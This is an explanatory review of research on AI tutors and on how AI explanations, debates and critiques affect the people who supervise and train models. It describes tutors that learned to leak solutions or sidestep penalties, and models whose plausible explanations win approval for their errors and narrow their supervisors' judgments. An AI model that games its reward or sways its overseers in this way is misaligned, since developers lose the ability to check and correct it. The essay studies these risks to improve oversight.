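
It is easy for a tutor to withhold answers, but hard to do so and still be useful to the student. In the second row, the researchers rewarded the tutor only for its student's success, and it learned to hand over the solution in nine conversations out of ten. Tutors with a low penalty for giving away the solution also found ways around the rule, such as asking the student to add the last two numbers. LearnLM almost never gave away a solution, but the student model hardly improved.

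The success score has a basic flaw as a measure of learning, because the student model attempts the same problem again with the conversation still in its context. A student that copies the answer can score as well as one that understands it, and the penalty is meant to make up for this. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test on different problems would be a better measure. They used only one student model and didn't try the tutor with real students.

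Adak and colleagues review other weaknesses of simulated students. They may act confused about something they can already solve, or reveal an answer that a real student wouldn't know. Teachers find them unrealistically attentive. A simulated student doesn't get tired and type "ok, next" to finish sooner, so training with one doesn't teach a tutor how to keep a bored teenager thinking. If the simulated student and the judge have the same blind spots as the tutor, the student can respond well to a poor lesson and the judge can rate it highly.

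Very few researchers have checked whether people learn from such tutors. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those ten tested whether the learning transferred or lasted. Scores for teaching quality therefore mostly measure whether a tutor's behaviour looks like good teaching.

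The review also describes an encouraging trial by Chung and colleagues, in which high-school students in a programming course practised with an AI tutor for five months. For some students, a system trained with reinforcement learning chose the order and difficulty of the problems, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. The students with the adaptive sequence did better in a final exam without AI. However, the training improved the choice of problems rather than the explanations, which came from the same tutor in both groups.

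This training method also needs a correct answer to check the student's answer against. The question of whether the Seattle strike was justified has no such answer, and a judge that only looks for leaked solutions would pass a tutor that steered the student by asking only about wages.

### What developers ask of their models

For questions like that, developers rely more on written principles. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should protect users' ability to reason for themselves, encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and be wary of promoting their own views. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but if she has said that she wants to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account.

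This seems like the right distinction, but a model can't always apply it. A student who pastes in 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 rarely says whether she wants to learn algebra or finish her homework. She may want both, and which one she would endorse on reflection could depend on whether someone asks her that evening or on the day of the exam.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, puts more emphasis on steering. The 2025 versions forbid a model to steer users to pursue its own agenda, and they list selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways it might do so. This describes framing quite precisely. It is less clear whether the rule covers an unintended leaning, such as the one in GPT-4o's strike summaries, since a model can emphasise one side without having an agenda.

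Both documents describe what the companies want, so they are not evidence of how the models behave or affect their users.

The companies have also built some of these ideas into separate modes for students. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT that asks questions and gives step-by-step hints before it answers. Anthropic and Google released similar modes the same year. Amanlou and colleagues note that there is still little controlled evidence from classrooms on whether such guidance improves what students can do alone.

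None of the trials described here tested one of these study modes. The closest comparison is probably GPTutor's chatbot, which also had instructions to ask questions and hold back solutions. It followed them, but the students who had early access did no better in their exams. The guarded chatbot in Turkey also produced no gain, though it did prevent a loss. A study mode may do better because models have improved a great deal, but these results give developers no reason to assume that it will.

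Students could also turn OpenAI's study mode off at any time. Those who left it on probably already wanted to work through the problem, so their exam results would be weak evidence of the mode's own effect.

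## When the person receiving the explanation supervises the model

If a chatbot leaves a student with a wrong rule about brackets, the harm is mostly to her own exam results. A supervisor's misunderstanding can do wider damage, because developers use her judgements to approve, correct or train the model. If she learned from the model what a good answer looks like, her approval is partly a result of the model's explanations.

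### How a framing returns as approval

Suppose a company trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers about labour history. One of the model's supervisors has never heard of the Seattle strike, so she asks the model about it before she starts work.

1. The model gives her an accurate answer, with two paragraphs on wages and one sentence on the halted city.
2. She comes away thinking of strikes mainly as disputes about wages.
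3. She compares two accurate answers about a different strike. One leads with wages and the other with how the city coped. The answer about wages seems more complete to her, so she chooses it.
4. Training on her choice makes the model slightly more likely to lead with wages.
5. The next supervisor asks the updated model about strikes and reads even more about wages.

Researchers have measured several of these links separately. GPT-4o's default strike summaries moved readers' opinions a little, and medical students kept an acquired bias after they stopped seeing the AI's labels. This kind of training makes approved answers more likely by design. But none of the experiments described here tested the whole loop by letting a model teach its supervisors, training it on their choices and checking whether its framing had become stronger.

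Even a slight preference could build up over several rounds of training. In a simple account of this training, each round multiplies the odds that the model writes a certain kind of answer by the odds that supervisors prefer it. If supervisors choose the answer about wages 55% of the time, the odds that they prefer it are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22. A model that led with wages in half of its answers would do so in 55% after one round, 60% after two and 73% after five. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, so real changes would probably be slower.

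The same loop would also strengthen a sensible emphasis. If wages really were the main cause of most strikes, the model would be improving, but a developer couldn't tell from the supervisors' approval, because they would approve either way. Training on human approval can also make a model's errors harder for people to spot. Algebra is safer because a supervisor can check a solution by substituting it into the equation, whatever the model has taught her.

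Explanations also influence AI models that developers use as judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, but only 29.7% when they also saw a plain justification. Their rejection of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, so overall accuracy dropped by less than two points. The justifications made most of the judges more likely to accept any answer, but didn't clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

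A model in training would earn approval for more of its mistakes if it explained them, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question did not increase approval of wrong answers. Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw justifications.

### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

Human reviewers were similarly ready to go along with an argument in an experiment at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports projects on social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real proposals on access to health care. Some of these people were the programme's own staff and reviewers, and the rest were students and recent graduates. Each person worked in two of three ways: alone, with a recommendation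 from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or with both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons.

Screeners agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions when they couldn't see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also read its reasons. On average, the reasons seem to have made little difference. The table shows how often screeners agreed with each kind of recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | With the recommendation | With reasons as well |
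|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Reasons increased agreement only on matters of judgement, where people had no quick way to check them. One such matter might be whether the proposal is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. A factual criterion might be whether the project has at least a prototype, which a screener can look up in the application. The programme's staff and reviewers were no more resistant to the reasons than the students were.

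Agreeing with GPT-4 more often would improve decisions if its advice were good. The researchers have reported the effect on quality somewhat differently over time. In the early manuscript, screeners who saw only recommendations chose better proposals, by outside judges' ratings, than those who worked alone or those who also read reasons. The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of AI help were better than none. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

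In all three accounts, people followed recommendations more often when given reasons, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. The accounts differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice.

Some features of the experiment probably made people easier to sway. Screeners had two and a half minutes for each proposal, and the researchers set GPT-4's pass mark high because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half the entries. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and may give better advice. An expert panel can also be wrong about an unusual idea, although it is hard to think of a better standard for a proposal nobody has tried.

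Nobody trained a model on these decisions, but they could easily have shaped GPT-4's later judgements without any training. The researchers had put examples of the previous year's screening decisions into GPT-4's instructions to show it what MIT Solve was looking for. If next year's instructions include decisions that GPT-4's reasons influenced, GPT-4 will be given its own judgements as examples of what MIT Solve wants.

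### Letting the supervisor see the evidence

A supervisor who can see the evidence depends less on the model's argument. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people recruited online eight claims each from fact-checking websites. An AI labelled each claim true or false, with a level of certainty. Participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

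People overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right, was certain, or gave an explanation. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. If supervisors behave the same way, those most likely to overlook an error will also be the least likely to check the documents.

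These are people's own reports of what helped them, and such reports have often been wrong. The documents were also unusually easy to reach. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people who had links to outside sources opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. But when Warren and colleagues piloted their own task without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question so that people would have to consider the AI's verdict.

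Seeing the evidence doesn't help much if the AI has chosen it selectively, as with the true but misleading details about conspiracy theories. A supervisor who opens both documents may find that they are genuine and support the verdict, but she won't know what the search left out.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A supervisor usually checks a sample of a model's answers, then approves the model for cases she will never see. An explanation is therefore especially useful to her if it helps her predict what the model will do in those cases. This is transfer in the sense used here, except that she is learning about the model.

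In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers helped 28 volunteers predict its answers to related questions. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a variation. For example, if the question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the variation might be whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

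After seeing the model's explanations, people's accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain this small may be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, though people may have felt surer partly because they were considering the same question a second time. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the question without an explanation.

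Explanations helped people predict GPT-4's answers when they contained a rule that also covered the new question, but misled people when they only sounded relevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Details like this sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

Older evidence was also discouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was proved unrelated to how well it helped them predict the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations contained useful information about the behaviour of every model tested, but it used another model, not people, to make the predictions. Hong and Roth also tested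 AI predictors, which improved by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points when given the explanations, while people improved by two. The comparison is loose because the AI predictors could decline to guess, but it suggests that explanations can contain information people don't manage to use.

AI evaluators can become overconfident too. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), they tried to predict the output of a forecasting model. With written explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92, but their accuracy rose only from 35.8% to 39.2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

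### Two models argue

In all of these experiments, the supervisor heard from only one side. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If one model leaves out that the Seattle strikers fed the city, its opponent can gain an advantage by mentioning it. The judge doesn't need all the information the models have, as long as she can follow their objections to each other.

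Early trials of debate with people gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they hadn't read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate about a story the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped human judges. In both later studies, debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so judges had some reliable evidence.

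In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) dropped the hidden text and used scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. All participants chose between two statements on a more specific question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

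| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with the group's answer decided by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The gains were significant for individuals who answered the same question again and for groups that voted. The single adviser argued for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others. If it argued for the right answer half the time, people who always believed it would have scored 50%, which is about what the participants who spoke with it scored.

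A score of 57.6% is modest when there are only two options and guessing would give 50%. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the final score isn't reliably above 50%. People also started below 50%, so guessing the second time would have raised their average score. The trial shows that a debate can reduce false beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that a debate makes people good judges.

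Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the gain was not significant. The interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%, so the debates may have taught people nothing they could use on another question. A related question after the debate about American policy might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned that airlines once flew supersonic aircraft could work this out.

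After a debate, 75% of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judges. A developer could train only on the confident judgements, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of all judgements.

The effect of debate on AI judges depended on the model. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps people judge will also help a small model.

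A debate can also frame the question for the judge. If one model argues that the Seattle strike was about wages and the other that it was about revolution, the judge may never think about how people ate during it. Debaters could also win by making more claims than anyone has time to check, as the persuasive chatbots did.

### Pointing out the flaws

An AI can also help a supervisor by criticising an answer without arguing for another one. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022). People looked for flaws in summaries of short texts, and those who saw a model's criticisms found about 50% more. The criticisms also helped them find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

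A criticism can be quick to check, like the highlighted route through the maze. A supervisor reading a summary of the Seattle strike might miss the false claim that the mechanics accepted the employers' raise, but she can confirm the error in seconds if a model shows her the sentence and a source that contradicts it.

In 2024, another OpenAI team trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. McAleese and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that it caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer of these false reports than it did alone. The reviewers were therefore still useful for deciding which criticisms to believe.

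These experiments measured what flaws people found while they could see the criticisms, so they don't show whether anyone became better at finding flaws on their own. A list of criticisms also affects where a supervisor looks. If a model points out three wrong dates in an answer about the Seattle strike, she may correct them and approve the answer without noticing that it leaves out the strikers' side.

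### Nine supervisors and one explainer

Developers can protect themselves against one person's mistakes by asking several people. Suppose nine supervisors judge an answer, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are, which has a probability of

the sum, for k = 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k supervisors out of nine. A majority of nine ordinary judges is therefore right about 90% of the time.

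If all nine first read the same AI explanation and it leads them all to the same judgment, each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is no more accurate than that, because nine identical votes contain no more information than one. If the explanation has this effect on only half of the answers they judge, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

A good explanation can also make a group of supervisors less accurate. If it raises each supervisor's accuracy from 70% to 80% but leads them all to make the same judgments, their majority vote will be right 80% of the time instead of 90%. An experiment that tested the supervisors one at a time would show only the ten-point gain in individual accuracy.

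The developer also can't use disagreement among supervisors as a warning sign. Nine independent supervisors would all be wrong about once in 50,000 answers, so a unanimous verdict would be very strong evidence. With the shared explanation, they always agree, and they are wrong 30% of the time.

Real supervisors are never fully independent, since they may have gone to similar schools and read the same newspapers. They also don't all follow the AI. In the proposal experiment, people who had read GPT-4's reasons still disagreed with it a quarter of the time. The true figure for nine supervisors who share an explainer should therefore lie between 70% and 90%, depending on how much more similar the explainer makes their mistakes.

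Most of the evidence on whether AI makes people more alike comes from creative writing and brainstorming. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the original model. So training on people's approval may narrow what a model suggests, which would be another way for the feedback loop to make opinions more uniform.

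Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where more than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing other ideas. When many of those ideas came from ChatGPT, the group's own ideas became more varied. So AI doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. The effect may depend on whether everyone gets much the same suggestion or many different ones.

None of these experiments measured whether people made the same mistakes, which is what matters for a panel of supervisors. The similarity of two reviewers' wording doesn't establish whether they reached the same verdict or overlooked the same flaw.

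Carro and colleagues' panels provide more direct evidence, though the judges were AI models rather than people. When seven judges discussed a debate, panels of different models became more accurate (from 58.3% to 64.3%), while panels of seven copies of one model did not (from 50.9% to 48.1%). Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference. In panels of three copies, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Copies with the right answer abandoned it more often than copies with the wrong answer corrected it.

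Discussion didn't help groups of people either. The share with the right answer was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it with one another.

At MIT Solve, two screeners normally judge each proposal separately and meet only if they disagree. If each is wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 42% of proposals and make the same mistake on 9%. If reading the same AI explanation makes them always agree, and each is still wrong 30% of the time, they will make the same mistake on 30% of proposals and never meet. The programme could show the explanation to only one screener, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument would be more likely to lead to a meeting.
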